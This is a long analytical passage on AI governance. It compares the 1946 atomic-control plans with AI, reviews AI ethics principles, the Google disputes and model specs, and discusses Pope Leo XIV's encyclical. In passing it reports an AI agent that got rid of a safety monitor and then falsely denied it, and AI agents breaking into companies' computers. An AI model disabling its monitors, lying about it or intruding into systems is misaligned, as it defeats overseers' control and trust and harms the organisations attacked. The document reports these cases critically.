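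An American law would not stop Moonshot from training whatever it could afford. Amodei considers the more ambitious kinds of global agreement unlikely. *Who Can Say No?* cites a more hopeful precedent from 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other inspect their missile sites. Counting missiles is easier than telling what a data centre is being used to train, so a similar agreement on AI would need new ways to verify it and two governments willing to sign it.

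## The atomic scientists' warnings and plans, 1945–1946

The United States and the Soviet Union argued over how to control the atomic bomb long before they agreed to inspect each other's missile sites. The American proposal of 1946 came largely from people who had helped to build the bomb, and some of their colleagues had warned the government about it before Hiroshima. This makes the case a good test of the substitution objection. The warnings did not stop the bombing, and the proposal failed. The scientists and their colleagues may have failed because they moralised instead of building institutions, or because they lacked the power to carry out their plans.

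### What the scientists asked for

The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb. In June 1945, seven scientists at its Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, sent a report to the War Department. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) advised against dropping the bomb on Japan without warning. It proposed first demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island. The United States could then use it on Japan if other nations and the American public approved.

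Their argument was mostly strategic. After a surprise attack, they wrote, other countries would not trust an American offer to give up such weapons. They argued that even readers who thought an agreement was impossible should want the United States to keep the bomb hidden, without even a demonstration, and extend its lead, because an arms race would start as soon as the world learned that the bomb worked. They expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome that lead. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, report that General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, usually estimated twenty years. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

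Franck and colleagues also outlined two systems of control. An international board could ration uranium ore so strictly that no country had enough for a bomb, though this would also rule out nuclear power. Or the board could let countries use as much uranium as they liked and track every pound. They insisted that no "paper agreement" would be enough without working controls.

The report came too late. On 1 June the Interim Committee, which advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson, had already recommended using the bomb as soon as possible and without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Four scientific advisers then considered a demonstration and reported on 16 June that they could think of none likely to end the war. One of the advisers, J. Robert Oppenheimer, directed the Los Alamos laboratory, where scientists designed the bomb.

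Leo Szilard, one of Franck's co-authors, tried a moral appeal instead. His first draft, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, asked the President to rule out any use of atomic bombs in that phase of the war, and 59 people at the Chicago laboratory signed it. In a covering letter, *Petition Request from Szilard to Edward Teller* (1945), he explained that the petition rested on "purely moral considerations" because a short petition could not deal properly with the practical ones. He softened the text to win more support. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), accepted that the United States might use the bomb if Japan refused to surrender after learning the detailed terms. Szilard and 69 others signed it.

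Neither President Truman nor Stimson saw the petition before Hiroshima, according to the museum's page on the *Szilard Petition*. Mitchell writes in *The First Nuclear Protest* that Groves had asked Winston Churchill's science adviser how to counter Szilard, and that the FBI was already following him.

Franck's group appealed mainly to the national interest and Szilard to conscience, but neither changed the decision, so moralising can't be the main reason they failed. They had to work through a small, secretive organisation that had already largely decided, and they could not appeal to Congress or the public without breaking the law.

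### "Technically sweet"

At a 1954 hearing on his security clearance, Oppenheimer described how builders put off such questions. According to the Department of Energy's *J. Robert Oppenheimer Personnel Hearings Transcripts*, he said that "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it", and that you argue about what to do with it only after it works. He said this was how it had been with the atomic bomb.

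Oppenheimer was explaining his views on the much more powerful hydrogen bomb. In 1949 he and other government advisers had opposed a crash programme to build one, partly on moral grounds. Physicists found a workable design in 1951, and he told the hearing that the advisers' report would have had a different tone if they had known of it. His moral objection had evidently depended in part on his doubt that the weapon would work.

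His remark leaves out why many scientists had joined the project. Franck and colleagues wrote that they had worked so fast because they feared Germany would build the bomb first. Germany surrendered in May 1945, but the work continued. By the time most of the scientists debated how to use the bomb, the army nearly had one and a committee had already made that choice.

Raising the question earlier might not have helped. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Churchill and President Roosevelt in 1944 and urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the project before the bomb existed. Bohr thought he had made an impression on Roosevelt, but Roosevelt came away wondering whether Bohr was a security risk. Only a few leaders could act on such advice, and Bohr had no one else to take it to.

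### An authority that would own the dangerous work

In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, its second-ranking official, to study international control of atomic energy. The committee gave the work to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public electricity and development agency. Oppenheimer, one of the five, taught the others the physics and wrote much of the plan, which they finished in under eight weeks.

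In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) concluded unanimously that most people's first idea, outlawing atomic bombs and sending inspectors to check, would fail if it relied on inspection alone. Atomic power and atomic bombs require much of the same work, so inspectors would have to find out what a plant's owners meant to do with its product. A single uranium separation plant would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. Few good scientists would want the job, and inspectors who did no research would soon know less than the people they were inspecting.

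The consultants therefore proposed that an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, rather than any country, should do the dangerous work. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and production plants, and carry out all research on atomic explosives. Under licence, countries and companies could still run small research reactors, make radioactive materials for medicine and eventually generate power. Uranium mining by anyone else would itself be a violation, so inspectors would not have to prove what the ore was for.

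This worked in theory because uranium was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction. Thorium could help make explosives, but only if uranium started the process. Uranium was therefore a control point, much as advanced chips are today.

The authority would also spread its plants around the world. Suppose it had ten, with two in the United States and two in the Soviet Union. If the system collapsed and each government seized the plants on its own soil, neither would start far ahead of the other, and the seizures would alert everyone else. The American delegate to the United Nations later estimated that a country could make a bomb within a year of seizing a plant, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, so the plan could not rule out a bomb, though it could give other countries time to respond.

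The plan also contained a technical mistake. Countries were to run their own power reactors on "denatured" fuel, which the consultants believed would be useless for bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe note that such fuel is not technically possible, so some of the work the plan left to individual countries was more dangerous than the consultants thought. The consultants had expected the line between safe and dangerous work to move, and gave the authority its own researchers partly so that it could redraw the line. But an authority with wider control would have been even harder for governments to accept.

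### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal, and let him alter it. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the speech he gave to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June, Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violations. He also wanted to end the great powers' right to veto such punishment in the Security Council. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a very different plan.

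| | Acheson–Lilienthal plan | Baruch plan | Gromyko plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and dangerous plants | The authority runs both | The authority runs dangerous plants; private firms keep a role in mining and refining | No international ownership |
| Punishment | Not specified | Swift international penalties, with no veto | Each country's own laws; the veto stays |
| When the United States gives up its bombs | At a later stage, with no date | Once the controls are working | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |

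Several Americans, including Acheson, thought Baruch was wrong to fight over the veto. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond as they chose, even with war, whatever the Security Council decided. But the Soviet Union expected the United States and its allies to outvote it in any UN body, and it relied on the veto for protection. Baruch was therefore asking the Soviet Union to give up an important protection, even though the United States would gain little from the change.

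The Spectator (1946), a British weekly, responded to Baruch's speech by calling for "a truce to great speeches" and a close factual study that could lead to practical plans. This was an early form of the substitution objection. Baruch had told the delegates that their problem was "more of ethics than of physics", but he then made detailed proposals in fourteen points, and the State Department had published the consultants' study in March. The complaint fits the Gromyko plan better, because that plan relied on a promise to disarm and kept the Soviet Union's veto over any international action against a violator.

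Neither side changed its position for six months. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the commission voted on Baruch's proposal on 31 December 1946. Ten members voted in favour, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not succeed without Soviet consent.

### What Congress built at home

Congress had meanwhile been working on a law to govern atomic energy within the United States. In October 1945 it considered a bill, backed by the army, that would have given the military a large role. Oppenheimer supported it, but most of the younger atomic scientists did not, and about thirty went to Washington that autumn to lobby. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that put civilians in charge, and Truman signed a revised version, the Atomic Energy Act, in August 1946.

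The Act gave a commission of five civilians ownership of the country's bomb material and nearly all the plants that made it. This was a national version of the kind of public monopoly that the consultants wanted for the world. Congress could create it because American companies and generals had to obey its laws, but no legislature could make laws that bound both the United States and the Soviet Union.

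The scientists warned about the bomb and then helped build an institution to control it, which is strong evidence against the substitution objection. But this effort drew their attention away from international control. Zaidi and Dafoe quote the historian Barton Bernstein, who found that in 1946 American scientists gave far more energy to civilian control than to examining the international plans.

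The Act also imposed much more secrecy than many of the scientists wanted. In February 1946, news of a Soviet spy ring alarmed the public and Congress. The final law kept information about making atomic weapons secret unless the commission released it, and barred the United States from sharing even industrial know-how with other countries until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards worked.

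This cut off Britain, which had paused its own bomb project during the war and sent its experts to the American one. Roosevelt had promised Churchill in a secret agreement that their countries would keep working together after the war, but most members of Congress didn't know about it. The British government had restarted research after Hiroshima. In January 1947 a small group of ministers decided to build a bomb, and Britain tested it in October 1952. The ministers might have chosen to build it without the Act, for prestige and because they doubted that America would always protect Britain. But they learned from the Act that an ally could withdraw a vital technology by passing a law, and European governments now have the same worry about American AI.

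### Why the talks failed

Baruch's terms are the most visible explanation for the failure. His plan called for an early survey of the world's uranium, while the United States would go on making bombs until the controls were working. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its research and of its ore, and would have to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue with the plan.

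Stalin probably didn't want an agreement, though a fairer sequence might have persuaded a government that did. Documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he followed the talks closely without necessarily thinking an agreement possible or desirable. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up making his own bomb.

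The American monopoly made officials in Washington less willing to compromise as well. Groves had been buying up uranium, and in December 1945 he claimed that the United States and its partners controlled 97% of the world's output. Because the buying was secret, few people could question his forecast of a twenty-year lead. Franck and colleagues had less information but made a better argument, which was that the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the world's land and so probably had large deposits of its own.

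Secrecy also hid how weak the monopoly was. The officers who wrote a January 1946 war plan did not know how many bombs existed. Their plan called for 196, counting reserves, but the United States had about seven at the end of that year.

The Franck Report had predicted that a surprise atomic attack would create mistrust and ruin the chances of an agreement to control the bomb. The Soviet Union did speed up its programme after Hiroshima. But a demonstration in the desert would also have shown Stalin that the bomb worked, and his spies had already told him a good deal about it. The two governments were also quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran, so a different use of the bomb would have removed only one source of mistrust.

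Better diplomacy could not easily have solved the problem of inspection. Inspectors thorough enough to reassure Washington would have found the Soviet Union's mines and laboratories, which would have shown American bombers where to strike. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. They think only very different circumstances might have prevented it, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or a more equal balance of power. Their judgement concerns a single case, but it is convincing. Correcting Baruch's mistakes would not have changed Stalin's aims or the danger of inspection, and the scientists' moral language had little to do with either.

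### How far the comparison with AI goes

People draw different lessons for AI from this episode. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted measures may be far more feasible than one powerful authority. It cites the International Atomic Energy Agency, which began work in 1957 with much weaker powers than Baruch had proposed. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, concludes in *Cold War to Code War* that states resist giving up sovereignty, and describes the power they give up in arms control as largely symbolic. That description does not fit 1946, when the Soviet Union would have exposed its programme to attack and the United States would have given up the weapon it was counting on to defend Europe.

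Zaidi and Dafoe wrote their study partly to draw lessons for AI, but they list many differences between AI and nuclear technology. Governments controlled early nuclear technology, whereas companies develop most AI. Everyone had seen what the bomb did to two cities, while AI may cause no comparable disaster before governments have to decide. Once a country can survive a nuclear attack and strike back, more bombs add little, but AI's military value has no such obvious limit. They also described AI in 2021 as more public and widely shared than nuclear technology had been. That is less true of the strongest models now, because developers hold some of them back, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Still, nothing in 1946 resembled an open-weight model.

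The consultants' design would be hard to copy for AI. Few suppliers control chips, as with uranium, but an unauthorised uranium mine would have been a violation in itself, whereas data centres do lawful work for millions of customers. An AI authority would have to either own much of the world's computing power or prohibit only certain training runs and check what each data centre was doing. Barnard and colleagues thought inspectors could not reliably check lawful facilities for unlawful work without other controls.

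People who warn about AI can also speak more freely than the Chicago scientists could. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies published their letter in July 2026, while Szilard's petition stayed secret until after the war. Publication lets today's employees try to persuade voters and legislators, but it gives them no more authority over a release than Szilard had over the bomb.

The atomic and AI cases are most alike in how a lead affects the willingness to negotiate. American officials who expected a long atomic monopoly in 1946 saw little need to make concessions, and in September 2026 Trump said he saw little reason for further cooperation with China on AI while America was ahead. Groves overestimated the American lead by about sixteen years. Nobody can tell whether officials are making a similar mistake about AI, partly because outsiders cannot examine unreleased American and Chinese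 models.

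## AI ethics principles and the people who build the systems

The Chicago scientists who warned about the atomic bomb had also helped to build it. When governments, companies and campaigners began writing ethical rules for AI in the late 2010s, most of the people writing the rules were not building the systems. The largest developers have since started to write moral guidance themselves and train their models to follow it, which raises the question of who may correct them.

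### Eighty-four sets of principles

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents of ethical principles for AI and found that 88% had appeared after 2016. Companies issued 19 of them and government agencies 18. The collection included OpenAI's charter. The surge in such documents lasted until about 2021, when UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI.

Jobin and colleagues sorted the contents of the 84 documents into eleven principles. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, fairness in 68, and responsibility and the avoidance of harm in 60 each, but no principle appeared in all of them. The same word could also mean different things in different documents. Transparency might mean publishing source code, explaining a decision in plain language or disclosing who had invested in a system. Data protection offices and nonprofits were the main supporters of audits,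 while companies mostly suggested technical solutions, which they would carry out themselves.

Only three of the documents were aimed specifically at developers or designers. Another 24 were aimed at the issuer's own staff or members, so engineers were among the intended readers, but the guidelines seldom specified what they should do differently.

Fairness is an example of the difficulty. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and 60 in the first group and 30 in the second would repay. A perfectly accurate model approves those 90 people. If fairness means equal approval rates, a bank that still wants to make 90 loans must approve 45 people in each group, so it refuses 15 who would have repaid and lends to 15 who won't. An engineer told only to make the model fair has to choose between approving the people who would repay and approving both groups at the same rate. Mittelstadt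 (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, warned that agreement on words like "fairness" hides political disagreement and leaves developers to settle it as they see fit.

### The comparison with medicine

Many of the guidelines resembled the classic principles of medical ethics, under which doctors should respect patients' choices, do good, avoid harm and act justly. Mittelstadt doubted that such principles would work as well in AI, because medicine had four advantages that AI development lacked.

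Doctors and patients share the aim of keeping the patient healthy, and the law requires doctors to put that aim first. A company that sells software for criminal sentencing owes its main duty to its shareholders, and the defendant is not its customer. Even public benefit corporations such as Anthropic and OpenAI do not have to put their users first.

Medicine also has a long professional history, including scandals that changed its rules. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and a 1974 American law followed the Tuskegee study, in which researchers had left Black men with syphilis untreated. AI developers come from many disciplines and had no comparable shared lessons.

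Hospitals also apply their principles through tested methods. An ethics committee can decide whether a particular trial exposes patients to too much risk, and later committees can learn from its decision. Researchers had invented methods for building values into software, but had tried them mainly in universities. Commercial teams had a reason to skip these methods, because consulting the people a system affects takes time and money.

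A negligent doctor can be sued for malpractice or lose their licence. Most software engineers need no licence, and their professional associations can do little more than expel them.

Mittelstadt admits that medicine's standards haven't prevented every abuse. He also cites a review of research on professional codes, which found that merely having a code had no detectable effect on unethical behaviour. Codes helped when they were part of an organisation's culture and somebody enforced them. This suggests that a body with the power to punish violations would have helped the 84 documents more than better wording.

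### An experiment with a code of ethics

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the effect of a code of ethics that the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body, had just updated. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience to imagine joining a company as lead developer. Half, chosen at random, learned that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture and saw a short version of it. The others learned only that the company had strong ethical standards.

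Everyone then answered 11 questions about situations such as collecting users' data or reporting a colleague's mistake. For each question, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on any question, among either students or professionals.

One question was whether the participant would write software to evade a test. The situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's diesel cars detected emissions tests and polluted less during them.

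| Would write the test-evading software | Saw the ACM code | Did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 5 of 29 (17%) | 7 of 34 (21%) |
| Professionals | 21 of 49 (43%) | 21 of 56 (38%) |

The experiment makes a large effect unlikely but could have missed a modest one. With about 50 professionals in each group, chance could easily produce a gap of up to 19 percentage points on a question like this. The group that didn't see the code had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment measured what the code's text added to a general moral message. It also measured intentions, which may differ from what people do at work under pressure from bosses and deadlines.

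McNamara and colleagues also noticed that none of the nineteen students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards had agreed to write the software. These students may have been more interested in ethics to begin with, since they were not randomly assigned to know about the scandal. Still, the result fits the history of medicine, where well-known disasters gave abstract duties a definite meaning.

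### Why building and criticising became separate

Building AI and judging it are treated separately partly because they require different expertise. Engineers can train a model, but judging its effects on a courtroom or a hospital takes lawyers, doctors and social scientists, who learn their trades elsewhere. The work is also divided within companies. Mittelstadt points out that large teams build these systems, that often nobody understands a whole system, and that developers may never see the harm it does. Critics also often ignored the builders. In *AI Ethics Is Simpler Than You Think*, published in The New Atlantis, Dominic Burbidge complained that much writing on AI ethics barely mentions programmers.

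Money and careers widened the gap. Companies reward engineers for shipping products on time, and an employee who objects publicly may lose their job. O'Sullivan argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that universities need the industry's funding, and that this funding draws young researchers towards speculative dangers and away from harms that AI already causes. He gives no figures for this shift, and some dangers that sounded speculative no longer are, since AI agents have broken into real companies' computers. But the incentive he describes is hard to avoid. Mittelstadt himself disclosed that some of his conference travel had been reimbursed with DeepMind's money.

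Outsiders also lacked access to what they wanted to judge. In late 2025 Richard Weiss, who did not work for Anthropic, got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long description of its intended values. Anthropic soon confirmed that it had used the document in training, and in January 2026 it published a full version (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new constitution*). The public could not criticise the text until Weiss found it, because few people outside the company knew it existed.

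Some critics chose to stay outside the AI companies. A philosopher who joins a laboratory may see unreleased models, but usually has to keep the company's secrets and can be fired by the people they criticize. A philosopher who stays at a university can speak freely, but about systems that the companies will not let outsiders examine.

Timing made the problem worse. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma about when to control a technology. Early on, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and habits depend on it, and change is slow and expensive. Oppenheimer had described scientists who argue about a weapon only after it works, but Collingridge showed that arguing earlier is also difficult, because the harm is not yet known.

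The dilemma helps explain why the guidelines were so vague. Someone writing in 2018 could not know that millions of people would soon ask chatbots for medical advice, so they could hardly have written a useful rule about it. Collingridge advised choosing technologies that people can correct later, and keeping them easy and inexpensive to correct. Engineers and critics have to work together to follow this advice, because engineers know what they can still change, while critics may notice problems first.

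### Ethics washing and two disputes at Google

Critics use the term "ethics washing" for ethical statements that make a company look responsible while helping it avoid outside control. Mittelstadt found the charge hard to dismiss. Signing a vague code costs a company nothing, improves its reputation and gives politicians a reason not to legislate. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger applied the term to the European Union's 2019 guidelines, which he had helped write. He said industry representatives had opposed the "red lines" he drafted, such as a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, and that the final text only called such uses matters of concern.

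It is hard to prove that AI ethics principles are meant to prevent regulation, because sincere principles can delay a law as effectively as cynical ones. The European Union's guidelines also did not prevent regulation, since it passed a binding AI law in 2024. A better test of a company's sincerity is whether it keeps a promise when doing so is against its interests.

In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued the programme with other suppliers, including Palantir, whose Maven system later helped select targets in Iran. In February 2025 Google removed the weapons ban from its principles. The employees' protest had changed what Google sold for several years, but the company's leaders could still drop the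 ban when they no longer wanted it.

A second dispute involved people whom Google had hired to criticise AI. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led its Ethical AI team. In 2020 they and several colleagues wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. It discussed the energy used in training and the prejudices that models absorb from internet text. Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names. She asked who had objected and why, and said that without an answer she would arrange a date to leave.

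Google ended Gebru's employment immediately. The company said it had accepted her resignation, while Gebru said it had fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work, including research on making models more efficient. More than two thousand employees signed a protest. In February 2021 Google dismissed Mitchell too, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. The paper appeared at an academic conference the following month.

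Dean may have been right that the paper left out useful research, but authors and reviewers routinely settle such disagreements without anyone losing a job. Google was developing the kind of model the paper criticised, and its managers could decide whether their own employees' criticism was published.

### Should critics work for the builders?

The Google case is a strong argument for keeping some critics outside. An employee who depends on a company for salary, shares and access may gradually come to judge it by the company's own standards, even if nobody threatens them. People call this capture. O'Sullivan's stronger claim, that AI companies' safety teams are "moral cover" for rapid development, is too sweeping. OpenAI's staff did warn their managers before the Hugging Face break-in, although the managers did not act.

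Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that every frontier laboratory, including his own, has incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing (Olah (2026), in *Address by Christopher Olah*). He listed commercial and geopolitical pressure, the wish to stay at the front of research, and pride and ambition.

Burbidge argues the opposite, that people will discover the ethics of AI by building it, much as scientists and chess players learn the standards of their activities by taking part. He therefore wants ethicists to work closely with programmers, and programmers to specialise in fields such as medicine or law and stay close to the people they serve. This would suit a tool for reading X-rays, whose builders can learn from radiologists what good work is. It is less useful for a general-purpose model, which nurses, burglars and armies may all use. Burbidge avoids the difficulty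 by treating AI as a simple and limited tool, but that description does not fit the models of 2026.

In *Making Coders Moral Is Not a Good Enough Answer to AI Ethics*, published in The New Atlantis, Brian Boyd replied that virtuous programmers also need companies that welcome their judgement. He observed that OpenAI had pushed out many of the programmers who held its founding ideals. The two positions could be combined as they are in medicine, where doctors learn ethics as part of their work and still answer to boards and courts that their hospitals do not control. Outside critics are most useful when someone has the authority to act on what they find.

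### Moral guidance inside the model

By 2026 developers could make principles affect a product without relying on each engineer to remember them, by writing down how a model should behave and then training it to behave that way. Anthropic calls its document a constitution. According to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), the company uses it to create training examples and to rank responses. For instance, a model might write two answers to a question about self-harm, and a second model might judge which fits the document better. Training then makes answers like the preferred one more likely.

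This is the kind of method for applying principles that Mittelstadt found missing in 2019. It also eases Collingridge's dilemma a little, because a developer that notices an unexpected harm can revise the document and train the next version differently. But already downloaded copies of an open-weight model would keep the old behaviour.

The method is far from reliable. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that training can teach the wrong behaviour by accident, and that a model may give the right answers in training for reasons that produce wrong ones elsewhere. The Model Spec is OpenAI's equivalent of the constitution. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company published a new version of it in October, a week after disclosing that an agent had got rid of a safety monitor and falsely denied it.

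The October version of OpenAI's Model Spec has five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty, human agency and care. These often conflict, so the Spec also ranks instructions. Users and developers can change most of its defaults but cannot override its hard rules, such as the one against helping to build a bomb. Anthropic relies more on character. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on virtue in Anthropic's constitution, and regrets that OpenAI has played down passages about kindness and loving humanity.

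OpenAI worries about taking on too much moral authority. It wrote in March that if it trained models to obey only instructions it thought good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". But it can't avoid moral choices by deferring to users. Under the Spec, the model should write a business plan for a tobacco company if a user asks for one, and it violates the Spec if it insists on an ethical justification first. People can defend that rule because it respects adults' choices or attack it because smoking kills, but either way it is a moral position, and it applies wherever people use the model.

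The companies largely choose these positions themselves. Askell and Carlsmith, who wrote most of *Claude's constitution*, trained as philosophers and work at Anthropic, much as Burbidge would recommend. At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change to the Spec, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final text. The company invites public comments and says many changes have come from them, but the public can't veto a change. In October, OpenAI moved the rule on controlling an action's side effects from the highest level of authority to one that users can override. Mowshowitz disliked this, although it may make little practical difference. Because the Spec is public, he could compare the two versions and complain, but OpenAI did not have to answer him.

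Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes discussions with scholars, clergy and philosophers from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. One participant told *Scientific American* that everybody at his meeting was keen to listen, but it was unclear what they would do with what they heard. Consultation can improve a document, but Anthropic chooses whom to invite and which advice to take.

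These documents therefore bring moral judgement and engineering together, but inside the companies. This improves on principles that engineers could ignore, and publishing the documents gives critics specific text to challenge. Writing them also gives a few dozen employees a new kind of influence over how a model answers hundreds of millions of people. Even independent advice on writing such documents is scarce, according to Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*.

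### What public testing institutes add

Public institutes have partly combined technical skill and criticism outside the companies. In 2023 Britain set up a task force with an initial £100 million, and it has since become the AI Security Institute. Like CAISI in the United States, the institute employs people who can test a frontier model themselves, so it does not have to rely on a developer's account of what the model can do. The two institutes measured how far Kimi K3 got in breaking into a company's network, whereas an ethics committee without engineers or computing power could only have warned of the risk.

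This is the kind of capacity that most of the 84 guidelines lacked, but it comes with little authority, since neither institute could stop Kimi K3's release. O'Sullivan also objects that Britain's institute concentrates on extreme, hypothetical risks while AI already in use harms workers and others. Cyberattacks are no longer hypothetical, but he is right that a test of hacking ability doesn't show whether software is setting an unreasonable pace for a warehouse worker.

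Such tests also don't settle whether the Spec's tobacco rule is right. Giving a government institute that decision would be risky, because officials could use it to impose their own politics on every model. A more modest job would be to check whether models behave as their developers have promised. OpenAI has published test scenarios that cover much of the Spec. An institute could write its own scenarios, keep them secret until the test and publish the results. This would show whether OpenAI's models follow the Spec or have only learned to pass OpenAI's tests.

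## Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI and its critics

Public institutes can check whether a model follows its developer's rules, but somebody still has to decide what those rules should be, and Pope Leo XIV doesn't think a few companies should decide alone. On 25 May 2026 he published an encyclical on AI. An encyclical is a formal letter in which a pope sets out teaching for the world's 1.4 billion Catholics, and this one also addresses everyone else. He had signed it on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on industrial workers, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). Critics soon complained that he had warned against the wrong way to build AI without explaining the right one. The atomic scientists faced the same complaint, but they had technical knowledge and soon had a plan,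 whereas the Vatican doesn't train frontier models or regulate AI companies.

### Property, power and AI

In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV (2026) contrasts two building projects from the Bible. At Babel, people with one language and one plan try to build a tower to heaven and end up scattered. In Jerusalem, Nehemiah finds the city walls in ruins, listens to the families and gives each a section to rebuild. Leo wants people to develop AI the way those families rebuilt the wall, sharing the decisions as well as the work.

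Leo thinks the present arrangement is closer to Babel. Governments used to direct most innovation, he writes, but private companies now lead it and have more resources than many governments. This understates what the strongest states can do, as the Commerce Department showed a few weeks later when its order took two Claude models offline. His description is more accurate for a country that hosts no frontier developer.

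Much of Leo's argument rests on two Catholic doctrines. One, the "universal destination of goods", holds that the earth's resources exist to sustain everyone. People may own property, but their right to it is never absolute. For example, a farmer who owns the only well in a village during a drought may charge for its upkeep, but may not keep the water while the neighbours go thirsty. Catholics hold this because they believe God gave the earth to everyone, but someone without that belief could reach the same rule by noticing that nobody made the water.

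Leo extends the doctrine to patents, algorithms, digital platforms, technological infrastructure and data, and objects when a few owners keep them without sharing them adequately. The argument about water doesn't carry over directly to algorithms, because people made them. For data, he also argues that many people produce it, so a select few should not control it.

Some of these goods are much easier to share than others. A developer that publishes a model's weights still has them, but a chip running a hospital's software can't run a bank's at the same time. Sharing can also do harm, since the release of Kimi K3 gave hospitals and criminals the same model. The doctrine doesn't settle whether wider access should mean open weights, cheap subscriptions or public data centres.

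Subsidiarity, the other doctrine, is about who should decide. It holds that a higher authority should leave families, local groups and communities to do what they can do themselves, and should help them do it. For example, a village school can choose its own reading books but may need a ministry to pay for the building. Pius XI set out the principle systematically in 1931, and Catholics have often used it to argue for limits on the state.

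Leo applies this principle to companies. In the digital world, he argues, the highest level is the large firms that hold "de facto power over the conditions of everyday life", rather than the state. A courier, for example, might lose her income when an algorithm wrongly flags her as a fraud and the delivery app closes her account. The company has then made a decision about her livelihood from far away and without consulting her. Leo asks for independent checks, transparency about algorithms, fair access to data and a way to challenge decisions. With these, the courier could learn why the system flagged her, and someone outside the company could correct the mistake.

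### Who decides what a moral AI is

Leo denies that better-behaved models would solve the problem. Making AI more moral would not be enough, he writes, "if that morality is determined by a few". He supports efforts to give AI systems good values, but wants the public to be able to debate those values and judge them by shared standards of social justice. Anthropic and OpenAI allowed that debate by publishing Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, but gave the public no power over the result.

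Agreeing on shared standards would be hard. Leo counts the right to life from conception among the rights that everyone has, and many people who share his worries about AI companies would disagree. In a public process, people would have to settle such disputes by voting or compromise, and they might well reject the Church's answer.

Pope Leo describes his aim as "disarming" AI. The Catholic Weekly's *Pope Leo XIV tells Vatican press conference AI must be disarmed* reports that he reached this view after listening to people's concerns, including warnings about autonomous weapons that humans can't effectively govern. He also applies the term to the competition among companies and countries for stronger algorithms and larger datasets, which he compares to an arms race. He argues that these competitors assume technical power gives them a right to govern. Disarming AI would mean rejecting that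 assumption, freeing the technology from monopolies and giving other communities a say in it.

Leo's demands about actual weapons are fairly specific. Investigators must be able to reconstruct how a decision was made, a human must keep effective control over lethal force, and countries need a common framework to slow the arms race. Under the first demand, investigators should be able to establish whether AI helped select the school at Minab as a target. Leo is less clear about what disarming the commercial race would involve. He sets no limit on computing power or anything else that inspectors could measure, whereas diplomats in 1946 could at least propose counting bombs and uranium plants.

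### "Beware" and "let us build"

In The Objective's *Babel Without Jerusalem* (2026), the economist Benito Arruñada complains that throughout the encyclical Leo knows how to say "beware" but struggles to say "let us build". He notes that the Church has centuries of experience in helping people judge hard cases, through confession, spiritual guidance and the training of priests, but he finds nothing in the encyclical about how AI could help train clergy or put demanding questions to people who want advice. He also argues that Leo treats good jobs as something a law can protect, when they depend on productivity, skills and investment. If rules make workers more expensive, an employer may hire fewer of them or automate sooner.

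The complaint about the clergy is harder to answer, because the Pope could start such a project without anyone's permission. The complaint about jobs is overstated, because Leo also asks governments to support businesses and invest in training, though he offers few specifics.

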